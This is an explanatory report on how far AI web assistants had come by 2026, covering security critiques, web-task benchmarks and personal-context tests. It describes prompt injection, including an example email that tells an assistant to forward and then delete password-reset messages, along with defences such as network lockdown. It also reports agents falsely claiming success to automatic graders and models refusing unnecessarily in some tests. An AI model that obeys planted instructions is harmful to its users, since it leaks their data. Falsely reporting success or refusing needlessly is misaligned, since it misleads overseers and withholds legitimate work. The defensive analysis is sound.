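Willison's objection starts from how a language model reads. The user's request, a web page and an incoming email all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Anyone who can get text in front of an assistant can therefore try to give it orders, an attack called *prompt injection*. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal a user's data when one system combines:

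- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker might control
- a way to send information out.

The dentist errand involves all of these. The assistant reads the calendar, reads a clinic's page or an email that appears to come from the clinic, and texts the partner. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

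Vendors sell filters that they say stop 95% of such attacks. Willison called that "very much a failing grade", and later gave the same verdict on 99%. On Karpathy's scale of nines, 99% is real progress, but he was mostly counting accidents, whereas an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a good defence may stop the same trick every time, but attackers can learn and change the trick.

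Whittaker's concern applies even without an attack. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can read their messages. An assistant on one of those devices can read the messages after the phone has decrypted them. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* summarises the argument as a structural incompatibility, because an agent that needs near-total access makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy.

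Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, adds that app makers cannot solve this alone. Apple, Google and Microsoft control the operating systems that other developers' apps run on, and they are building agents into those systems. Signal now blocks these agents from capturing its screens by default on phones, though users can turn this off. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed the change on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The block covers only some routes. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions*, reports that Reuters had found Muse could read Signal messages through Android notifications and Mac permissions.

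Whittaker also doubts that the benefits justify the risk. In *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), she dismissed what AI offers consumers as "yawn-inducing conveniences" and blamed pressure from investors for "reckless deployments that bypass security teams". The sign-ups for Muse suggest that many people want the conveniences. Human secretaries pose a similar risk because they also read their bosses' messages. The difference is mostly scale, since a flaw in a popular assistant exposes millions of people on the same day instead of one office.

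Willison thinks the only reliable remedy is to remove one of the three ingredients, and that the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to restrict. In June 2026 OpenAI began to offer Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison liked it because fixed rules enforce the limits, so an attacker cannot trick an AI into lifting them. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security said the mode "is not meant for everyone" and makes the product less useful.

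This drawback is severe for web tasks. An assistant can summarise a page without sending anything, but it cannot book a dentist that way, because submitting the form sends a message to the outside world. A workable compromise might let it contact only the clinic and the partner for that errand, with software outside the model enforcing the list. This assistant would be much narrower than the one Altman described.

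The best evidence against this view comes from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which software, instead of the user, screens the agent's actions. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded. One of the company's engineers spoke of "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote in August that he would love to believe this but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack and said he did not see how auto mode could stop it. He accepted, however, that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command when one appeared among the usual requests for approval.

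If the result holds for assistants that read strangers' emails as well as for programming tools, better models and automatic checks may be enough, and Willison's argument will be much weaker. Whittaker's argument will still apply, because even an assistant that resists every attack reads the messages.

### What they expect by 2028

None of these arguments depends on models ceasing to improve. All sides accept that an assistant needs private data to be useful, though Meta treats this as a selling point and Whittaker sees it as the problem. OpenAI and its critics agree that some actions need to be checked, but disagree about who or what should check them.

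Hardly any of these people have given a date for unattended errands, so their expectations for 2027 and 2028 have to be inferred from their arguments. If Altman and Brockman are right, assistants should handle routine bookings, returns and cancellations with few approvals during 2027. Meta might reach its cost target late that year, if Loosemore's guess is right, and offer Muse much more widely. By the end of 2028, unattended errands should be ordinary, and Gates's forecast of a capable assistant for anyone online should have come true easily. OpenAI also envisions users having teams of dots but gives no date.

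Karpathy's decade runs to about 2035. On that view, assistants will be clearly better in 2027, but users will still check anything that matters. By 2028 some narrow jobs may be dependable, such as changing a flight with an airline that has built a connection for the purpose. An assistant that can take on whatever its user needs would still be several years off. Kapoor and colleagues give no date, but their argument also implies that progress will be uneven, because the slowest institutions will hold back the errands that depend on them.

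Whittaker and Willison expect thefts and leaks to continue through 2027 and 2028 as long as products combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication, and probably to grow as people connect more accounts. Willison had predicted a security disaster among coding agents in 2026, which he likened to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and said in August that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year. In their view, the safe assistants in 2028 would be those with tight limits on what they can read or send.

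Much of what the three views predict could happen at once. In 2028, tens of millions of people might use an assistant every day, still check its important bookings, and occasionally lose data to an attacker. The views differ mainly on whether a typical user will be able to stop checking by then, and whether stopping would be wise.

### Five questions that divide them

1. Do web benchmarks measure the errands people actually have? OpenAI treats high scores on browsing and computer use as a sign that Astra is ready for real work. Kapoor and colleagues would expect such scores to flatter it, because a test needs answers that somebody can check. Karpathy is "very unimpressed by demos", and a benchmark that allows hand-picked tasks or generous hints has some of the same faults.

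2. Does the assistant understand the user's situation? Saved memories and connected accounts supply many facts, but the three o'clock school run may appear in none of them. Optimists expect more data and more use to fill such gaps. Karpathy's complaint that agents do not learn on the job implies that part of the problem will remain even when the data is there.

3. Does an assistant that usually succeeds come to succeed almost always? This decides between one nine per model generation and one nine every two years or so. At the faster rate, assistants could be dependable in 2027 or 2028. At the slower one, they would still be making weekly or monthly mistakes for many users.

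4. Can a user trust it with accounts, messages and money? An honest mistake and a successful attack may both empty a bank account, but they call for different defences. A model that makes fewer mistakes may still obey a planted instruction, and an approval button does little good if the user presses it without reading.

5. Will websites let it in? SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) counts Amazon, Walmart and various financial institutions among the companies putting up barriers to unauthorised AI bots. A perfect assistant still cannot buy from a shop that refuses to serve it. Neither faster models nor safer designs settle this question, because the decision belongs to the shop and, in some cases, to the courts.

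The question about benchmarks concerns the evidence. The other four concern conditions that an assistant must all meet to complete an errand unattended. An assistant that knows the right dentist, books reliably and resists every attack will still fail if the clinic's website blocks it.

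## What web-task benchmarks show

OpenAI's case for Astra rests partly on benchmark scores, whose value depends on the quality of the tests. Some of these tests require little more than a competent web search, others give credit for partly completed tasks, and hardly any end with a real booking or payment.

### The parts of a test

OSWorld, the test of desktop tasks that several forecasters used, works like most of these benchmarks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a saved copy of a computer with particular files and windows already open, and a checking script. The agent works until it reports that it has finished, something crashes, or it runs out of steps. The script then passes or fails the run based on the state of the computer, such as whether the right file exists with the right contents.

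The step limit can change a score a lot. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take.

The choice of grader matters at least as much. A script can grade a task well when the task has one correct end state. But a request like "find a good family hotel near the station" has many acceptable answers, so testers ask people to grade the runs or use a second language model as a judge. A model judge is faster and costs less than people, but it makes its own mistakes, such as passing a run because the agent wrongly reported success.

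### Copied websites, live websites and whole computers

WebArena, one of the best-known web tests, runs on copies of websites that the testers host themselves. Every agent therefore sees the same pages, mistakes don't affect real orders, and a program can check the site's records afterwards. But modern websites are very hard to copy in full, so tests of this kind cover only a few, and the copies lack the redesigns and robot checks that an agent meets on the real web.

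WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web send agents to live websites instead. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* gives examples from Online-Mind2Web. An easy task is to open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin. A medium one is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. A hard one is to find the cheapest package of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa. People do look for such things, but grading is harder because the right answer changes from day to day.

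OSWorld covers a whole computer, including spreadsheets, an image editor and system settings as well as the browser. Its median task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026 the same group introduced a much harder successor. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its main results limit the agent to 500 steps.

One task requires the agent to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account and charges on a copy of a bank's website, and gets the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. It may also have to ask the user, played by another language model, about an inconsistency in the documents. Although this is office work, the agent has to collect facts from several places before it can submit anything, as in the dentist errand.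 Most of the benchmark is further from everyday life, and research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks.

BrowseComp is narrower. It consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web, and the agent never has to change anything on a website. In the dentist errand, the equivalent would be finding which clinics in town open on Saturdays. AutomationBench covers business workflows. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that its maker is Zapier, which sells software for linking business applications.

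Two suites from April 2026 were designed to fill gaps left by the others. For *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) took 200 long tasks, most of them involving several websites, from records of real browsing sessions and ran them on the live web. Pass-or-fail grading gave too little information about such long tasks, so the researchers graded each one on about six criteria. They also divided the score by the number of steps, and even the best agents earned only 1.15% per step, the same as an agent that got full marks in 87 steps. Long tasks keep this figure low even for a perfect agent, which could earn at most about 1.7% per step on a task that needs 60 steps.

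*ClawBench* (2026) is closer to what people want from an assistant. Its everyday tasks involve entering a user's information into live websites, for example to fill in a form or place an order. The testers intercept the last, irreversible request before it reaches the site so that they don't place hundreds of real orders. A judging agent then decides from recordings of the run whether the task was on course to succeed.

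### From 90% to 61%

By early 2025, several developers had reported that their web agents succeeded on close to 90% of WebVoyager tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted that web agents were that good. They noted that WebVoyager covered just 15 websites and that a language model had generated many of its tasks. They also built a deliberately crude agent that typed a query into Google, clicked on a result and looked for the answer there. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

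The researchers built Online-Mind2Web as a replacement, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older crowdsourced collection, and found that 47% either no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. The final set contains 167 of the old tasks, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related test, and 75 new ones for busy websites. They left out ambiguous requests and any site whose anti-bot defences would have stopped an agent. The crude search agent solved only 22% of a sample from this set, and almost none of the hard tasks.

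The researchers ran six agents on the new test. Each started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google. At least two people graded every run from the screenshots and the record of actions, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude 3.7, in 56.3%. The other four succeeded in 28.0% to 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple design from early 2024.

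Browser Use, an open-source agent, had the largest drop. Xue, Qi and colleagues wrote in a blog post about the study that its makers had claimed "a whopping 89% success rate", but it scored 30.0% on the new test.

Between the two tests, the tasks became harder, agents could no longer use the Google shortcut, and human graders replaced an automatic judge that had often counted agents' false reports of success as real. The study does not separate the effects of these changes. A later paper, *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), says the result shows that agents are up to 59% less competent on live websites than "static benchmarks" suggest, which is probably a misreading. Browser Use's score did fall by 59 points, but WebVoyager also used live websites, so the live web cannot explain the difference by itself.

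Agents succeeded much less often on harder tasks. On easy tasks, which a person can do in five steps or fewer, Claude 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%. Across all six agents, the average success rate fell by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks, and by another 15 from medium to hard tasks, which need at least 11 steps.

Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting. It often overlooked a limit on price or date, or set the wrong one. This is a serious weakness in an assistant that has to find a dentist's appointment after three o'clock on a weekday. Operator was also slow. It took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

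Careful human grading makes this the most trustworthy of the 2025 results, but all six agents are now obsolete.

### How one test produced both 42% and 97%

Online-Mind2Web has since become a standard test for web agents, but its published scores differ widely. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models in two harnesses, with 22 runs in total. The best result was 42.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness. Müller, the chief executive of the company behind Browser Use, reports that its commercial agent scored 97% on the same 300 tasks.

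Age partly explains this. Princeton's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists no model newer than August 2025, because the researchers have stopped adding models to study reliability instead. Müller's post is undated, but it compares Browser Use with GPT-5.4, a model from 2026.

The harness also affects the score. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5 scored 32.0% with the other harness, the open-source version of Browser Use. That was ten points lower than with SeeAct, and the run cost at least twice as much, even though Browser Use is supposedly more modern.

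Browser Use had Claude Code improve its harness. Claude Code studied the failures, changed the harness and ran the test again, 20 times in each session, with many sessions in parallel. The biggest gain came from letting the web agent write short Python programs to extract information from a page's code, in addition to clicking and typing.

Scores also depend on the judge. Browser Use replaced the original judge, which works from screenshots, because it treated anything an agent had collected with a program as invented. The new judge is itself an agent. Müller says the company aligned it with human judges but gives no rate of agreement. Xue and colleagues graded the same Operator runs with two versions of their own automatic judge and got scores of 71.8% and 58.3%, while people gave 61.3%.

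Differences of 10 or 13 points are large, but even together they would explain less than half of the 55-point gap, so most of the improvement is probably real. It is less clear how far it extends beyond these 300 tasks. Müller acknowledges that the automated method tends to find solutions that work for only one task, and reports spending most of the time on each merge rejecting them. The company also held back some tasks from the loop as a check, and it published its prompts, results and verdicts. It kept all 300 tasks in the final score, while Müller says many rivals remove those they consider impossible.

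Another test from the same company suggests that 97% is too high as a general figure. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports results on 100 tasks that include filling in forms, handling PDFs and combining information from several live sites. Claude Fable 5, running in the open-source harness, came first with 80.0%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 68%. Claude Fable 5's run cost $580.87, or about $7 for each completed task. That is a reasonable price for an hour of research, but few people would pay it for a small errand such as rescheduling a dentist's appointment.

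### Scores up to late 2026

The longest series of scores comes from OSWorld. OpenAI's Operator scored 38.1% in January 2025, and by that July the best system scored 60.8% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in 2026, above the human score of 72.4%, according to OpenAI as reported by the technology news site DevStyler. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0%, according to a table in R&D World (2026).

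The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks, because XLANG Lab's estimate of about 72% for humans dates from the original study, before the group repaired several hundred faults in the test. People might well do better on the repaired version. Even so, agents are clearly now good at two-minute computer tasks.

AI agents were still poor at long tasks in June. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. That was the best result among the models XLANG Lab tested, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Opus 4.8's *partial score*, which gives credit for the parts of a task an agent gets right, was higher, at 54.8%.

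Of those two numbers, only the completion rate matters for an unattended errand. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, so an agent that fills in an expense claim perfectly but forgets to submit it could pass nearly all of them, and the employee would still not get the money.

The agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Most everyday errands are at the short end or below it, so the overall figure probably understates how well agents would handle them, but the two models still failed more than three-quarters of the shorter tasks. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to agents losing track of constraints, missing messages and guessing when they should have asked. Few failures came from clicking on the wrong thing. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt,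 or roughly $350 per completed task.

GPT-6 Astra has a much higher score. OpenAI published these figures at its launch:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – | – |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% | – | 87.4% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 17.4% |
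| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | – | 48.7% |

The 72.6% in the first row is a partial-credit score, and OpenAI's table doesn't include a completion rate. The best result on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025 happened to be 72.6% too, but it counted only finished tasks. OpenAI's score is also hard to compare with the 54.8% from June because OpenAI used a later release of the test, included only the tasks that work without an internet connection, and reported each model's best score across effort levels.

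A model's partial score doesn't determine its completion rate. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks and Opus 18.2%. Astra very likely completes more than a fifth of tasks, which was the record in June. How many more is unclear, and a forecast about unattended errands depends on that number.

Astra's speed is easier to appreciate. In OpenAI's simulations it needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

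The leading models now have nearly the same scores on BrowseComp, but they still differ widely on AutomationBench, where Astra scores more than twice as high as Sol. Finding facts on the web is nearly a solved problem, and models seem to be improving quickly at business workflows from a low base.

In mid-November, the newer models Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, second and third on a general index of AI ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That ranking is a poor guide to web tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on an earlier version of the index but trailed it by ten points on AutomationBench.

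Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, is somewhat more relevant. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. But this is not mainly a test of websites either. XLANG Lab calculated that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the test's public tasks.

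### Faulty graders, changing sites and leaked tasks

Some of the failures counted in these scores are benchmark errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the cases where the models gave different answers, plus a sample of the rest. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of runs, the agent had done the task but the grader had marked it as failed, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

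The rate of wrong verdicts varied a lot between benchmarks. The reviewers found none among 24 runs on WorkArena, which tests agents on office software and checks specific records. On WebArena, 5 of 23 runs marked as failures were successes, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery data.

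Corrections on this scale would not change the overall picture. If an agent passes 60 tasks in 100 and a tenth of its failures were really successes, its true score is 64%. But as agents improve, broken tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Müller blames Browser Use's last few failures on unavailable sites, unclear requests and pages that have changed.

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not find runs wrongly marked as successes, which also occur. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks, in which people confirmed only about 84% of the successes that the benchmarks' own rules had recorded. For at least some agents, the rules missed more successes than they wrongly recorded. On WebArena, Claude 3.7 scored 30.8% under the rules, 55.1% with human graders, and 64.1% with a model judge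 that read the pages' code.

Changes to websites do more lasting damage to benchmarks. XLANG Lab needed about ten people and two months to deal with more than 300 reported problems in the original OSWorld. Some arose because websites had changed. Budget, the car rental company, had added a CAPTCHA, and an internet speed test had removed the download button that one task required. Other problems were the testers' own mistakes, such as a grading script that accepted only one treatment of the blank line between two paragraphs that the agent had to double-space.

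Testers have responded with audits and better judges. A two-month repair of OSWorld produced OSWorld-Verified, although 10 of the 57 failures that Dong and colleagues later took from it were still graded wrongly. For OSWorld 2.0, two people solved every task themselves, and the team looked for ways to cheat and for good answers that the grading script would reject. In one kind of loophole they describe, a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the stops, so a driving route would pass.

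Xue and colleagues' automatic judge uses a model to list a task's requirements, pick out the screenshots relevant to them, and then decide whether the agent completed the task. Its best general-purpose version agreed with people 85.7% of the time. Many of its errors cancelled out, so the average success rate it gave an agent was within 3.8 points of the human one. That is accurate enough to show that Operator was better than SeeAct, but not to tell whether an agent scoring 97% is really better than one scoring 93%.

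Repairs also leave several versions of a test in use. OpenAI notes that its OSWorld 2.0 figure for Claude comes from the official test, not the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic described for Fable 5.1. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent typed commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, whereas most official results rely on the screen alone. It also used the same Qwen model to do the tasks, play the user and help with the grading.

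The hardest objection to answer is that agents may have seen the test before. Developers publish tasks and sometimes answers so that others can check their work, and those pages can end up in a model's training data. An agent with web access can also come across the answer during the test. Dong and colleagues recommend blocking outside lookups when a test uses copies of websites, and labelling each version of the tasks and the grader. OpenAI's offline tasks happen to prevent lookups during a run, but the model may still have learned the tasks or answers in training.

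Deliberate tuning is a milder version of the same problem. A company that spends months on 300 public tasks will get better at those tasks, and probably somewhat better at using the web in general. Browser Use's held-back tasks are a sensible precaution, but new tasks from someone else would be more convincing. The drop in scores from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web shows how much new tasks can change the results.

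### Logins, payments and the last click

The tests leave out some tasks and sites that users need, and better graders can't fix that. According to *ClawBench*, live tests such as WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web mostly involve looking for information. In the hard travel task, the agent has to find the cheapest package, and it succeeds without entering a passenger's name or a card number. Xue and colleagues excluded sites that block robots, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure how well agents navigate. But their results don't show whether an agent could help a user whose clinic has such a site.

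Agents can do much more on copied websites than on real ones. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent can read a bank statement or submit an insurance claim because the bank and the insurer are fictional. XLANG Lab used copies partly to avoid the robot checks and redesigns of real sites, so a high score is not evidence that a real bank would let the agent in. Only 6 of the benchmark's 108 tasks test whether the agent consults the user at the right moment.

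Most of these results come from a single attempt at each task, so they do not measure consistency. Few of the tests depend on knowing a particular user, though some newer benchmarks are built around personal data. Safety is usually tested separately.

The evidence is strongest for the early steps of the dentist errand. Online-Mind2Web measures tasks like finding the open slots on the clinic's page, and good agents now complete them most of the time. Comparing the slots with a calendar and old messages is closer to the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where agents earn a lot of partial credit but, at least in June, seldom finished. ClawBench tests agents on real sites' forms up to the button that submits the change. Its software then blocks the request, so the test ends before the clinic can reply that somebody else has just taken the slot.

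## Whether assistants understand a person's context

Most web benchmarks put everything the agent needs into the request, which real requests like the dentist errand do not. Several newer benchmarks test whether software can fill such gaps from a user's records. Their results are easy to misread unless one separates four abilities, because a system can be very good at one and poor at another. In the dentist errand, they look like this:

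- Finding a stated fact. A confirmation email from March names the dentist, Dr Okafor.
- Keeping a fact up to date. Suppose Dr Okafor retired in June, and the user mentioned it in a message to a friend. The March email is still in the inbox, but it is now wrong.
- Inferring something that nobody stated. The user never wrote down the school run, but texts "at the gates" to the partner at about three o'clock most Thursdays.
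- Deciding whether a fact should affect this action. The assistant also has records of the user's dislike of mornings and search for a new job. The dislike of mornings should probably influence the booking. The job search should stay out of the clinic's form, even if an interview is the reason for the change.

Somebody could usually look up the answers to the first two. The others require judgement, and even a person who knew the user well would sometimes get them wrong.

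### Where the facts come from

In the simplest method, the harness keeps a short written profile of the user, such as "Dentist: Dr Okafor. Prefers afternoons. Partner: Sam", and adds it to the model's input. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry memories from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (2026) treats it as current practice to put these memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. Users who can see their profile can correct it, but if they don't, it becomes outdated. The model also receives the whole profile every time, including the dentist's name when the user asks about car insurance.

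Another method is to search the user's mail and calendar when a request comes in, as Siri does with the iPhone's index. Simple search matches words. Many newer systems also turn each message into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They do the same with the request and rank the messages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖),

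where q is the vector for the request and m the vector for a message. The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The harness then passes the few highest-ranked messages to the model.

A relevant message doesn't always resemble the request. *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that failed to work out that a user's favourite baseball team was the Baltimore Orioles. The team appeared in several records, but none contained the words "favourite team". Search can also return facts about the wrong person. For example, "Dr Patel is lovely, ask for her" may be from a friend talking about their own dentist.

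If a person's records fit in the model's context window, developers can skip the search and include them all. This avoids leaving out anything relevant, but the model then has to pick out one message from June among thousands and treat it as overriding an email from March.

A more elaborate method is to extract memories from past sessions. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which software extracts facts, stores them, retrieves those relevant to a new request, and later revises them. Some systems keep the facts as separate notes, while others link them in a graph that might connect Dr Okafor, the dentist, to the clinic and the clinic to the user. If the user changes clinics, the link suggests that the dentist may have changed too.

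A mistake during extraction can last a long time, because the assistant treats the saved note as true in later sessions. *DyadMem* (2026) therefore sets strict rules for what software may save. For example, the software must never save the assistant's speculation, and it must not record that a user's shoe is broken just because the user asked "is my shoe broken?"

PACMEM, a method that Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) published with their benchmark *PersonaTrail*, shows how software can get from single events to habits:

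1. A language model splits a browsing log wherever the user moves on to a different activity.
2. The software joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same goal and writes a factual memory of each episode, with a title, times, page addresses and the user's actions.
3. It links factual memories whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. A language model then reads each linked group and writes a preference memory, such as a favourite shop or genre.
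4. When a request arrives, the software retrieves candidates from both kinds of memory. It adds episodes from any date the user mentioned, and a language model picks the most useful entries for the agent.

A group of similar events isn't always a habit. If someone breaks a tooth and sees an emergency dentist three times in a fortnight, the visits would probably end up in one group, even though that dentist hasn't become their usual one.

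Finally, an assistant can read the screen, either as it is now or in saved screenshots. But a screenshot often doesn't show what the user did on the page. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) used image search to find the past session that revealed a given preference. The search found the right session every time for preferences about location, diet or brand. When the preference was whether to save products to a wish list or put them in the cart, it found the right session only 5% of the time, because the pages look nearly the same either way.

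### Five tests of personal context

Early benchmarks mostly tested memory for conversations. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chat histories and tests, among other things, whether a model uses the latest version of a fact and abstains when the history has no answer. PersonaMem simulates conversations in which a user's preferences change. PersonalWAB tests actions rather than answers, using 9,070 shopping requests, but its agents work from purchase records and call functions, so they don't have to operate a web page.

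Five newer tests come closer to the dentist errand. For *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) gave models a synthetic person's messages and calendar, then asked questions ranging from simple recall to deciding how to act. AdaptArena requires an agent to infer a preference from screenshots of earlier browsing and use it on a website. Some PersonaTrail requests depend on a preference, and others refer to an event, as in "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday."

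Each task in Persona2Web comes in three versions. In its clearest version, one task asks for female doctors near Southside Jacksonville on a named website. The vaguest version replaces these details with "my usual area", "my preferred provider gender" and "my preferred website". For RealWebAssist, Ye, Shi and colleagues recorded students telling a human helper what to do on the web, then tested whether models would have clicked in the right places.

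| Test | Source of context | Size | Systems tested | Best result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ContextBench, October 2026 | Messages and calendars of 100 synthetic people | 4,810 questions and requests | 5 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% average score on decisions about how to act | 94.8% on facts from one app |
| AdaptArena, September 2026 | Screenshots of browsing by 10 synthetic users | 480 tasks on copies of 3 websites | 6 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 15.6% success | 82.9% when told the relevant preference |
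| PersonaTrail, July 2026 | Browsing logs of 100 synthetic users | 2,524 requests on 317 live websites | 6 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.7% success on preferences at one website, 26.4% across several | At most 2% without the history |
| Persona2Web, 2026 | A year of web activity for each of 50 synthetic users | 150 sets of requests on 105 live websites | 5 models in 2 harnesses, including o3 and GPT-4.1 | 13% success on the vaguest requests | 0% without the history |
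| RealWebAssist, 2026 | Spoken instructions from 10 real users | 107 tasks on 66 websites | 15 systems, including o3 | 14.0% success | 93.4% for a human helper |

The percentages are not comparable with one another. PersonaTrail counts a task as done when the agent reaches the right page, while RealWebAssist counts a task as done only if the model gets every instruction right, and its tasks average about 18 instructions. None of the five includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so today's best assistants would very likely score higher on all of them.

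### From finding a fact to using it

P-ContextBench has the clearest comparison between recall and action because it tests both with the same models and records. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, scored 94.8% on facts from a single app and 86.0% when it had to combine messages with the calendar. It scored 72.9% on facts that had changed over time, 74.5% on unstated patterns such as a person's motives, and 64.2% on decisions about how to act. Four cheaper models scored 36% to 55% on the decisions.

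In 81% of the failures involving changes over time, the model left out something it needed. Only about 10% came from a wrong or outdated idea of the current situation. In one task, the model had to say whether a family still planned to leave its house. It correctly answered that the family would stay and add a rail and grab bars, but missed two of the facts behind the decision.

Each request for action conflicts with something in the user's life. In one, a user who feels fine this week asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. The model has to work out from scattered messages which pill the user means and why it matters, then refuse and suggest asking the doctor. In 38% of failures, models did not recognise the relevant constraint. They refused unnecessarily in 14% and did something unsafe in 9%.

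Some of these grades are debatable. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a user with diabetes wants to buy chocolate, and the assistant is supposed to warn, ask or suggest something else instead of just complying. But the chocolate may be a present, and many people would dislike a shopping assistant that comments on their health. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge more than 95% of the time, but they checked whether it had applied the rules correctly, not whether a real user would want those rules.

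Sonnet got full marks in all three runs on only 4.8% of the action requests, compared with 84.9% of the single-app questions. The researchers call this a reliability gap, but that is only partly right, because Sonnet's 64.2% average includes credit for partly correct answers and the 4.8% figure doesn't. Its worst run on the action requests averaged 63.1%, close to that 64.2%, so many of its answers may have been incomplete in every run rather than varying in quality between runs.

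In AdaptArena, the search found the right past session 72% of the time. Depending on the model, the agent then acted in line with the user's preference in 23% to 30% of tasks and completed 10% to 16%. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro the one preference that mattered, it succeeded in 82.9% of tasks, so the websites were not the main obstacle.

The harness used GPT-5-nano, a very small model, to read preferences from the screenshots, whichever model was browsing, so these results aren't strong evidence that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are bad at inferring preferences. Two people who looked at the same kind of raw records identified the preference 86% of the time. A harness that let the larger model read the screenshots might do much better.

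AdaptArena also tests fairly directly whether agents can tell which preferences are relevant. In one condition, the agent got the user's complete profile of twelve preferences and had to work out which applied. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was 68.3%, about 15 points lower than when it got only the relevant preference. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 20 points. A correct profile helps a lot, but irrelevant preferences in it lower the success rate even when they are accurate.

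Tasks that depend on more than one preference are harder still. With the normal harness, GPT-5.4 completed 20.4% of tasks that depended on one preference and 5.0% of those that depended on two. The dentist errand depends on at least three facts about the user: who their dentist is, which day they are free and how to contact their partner.

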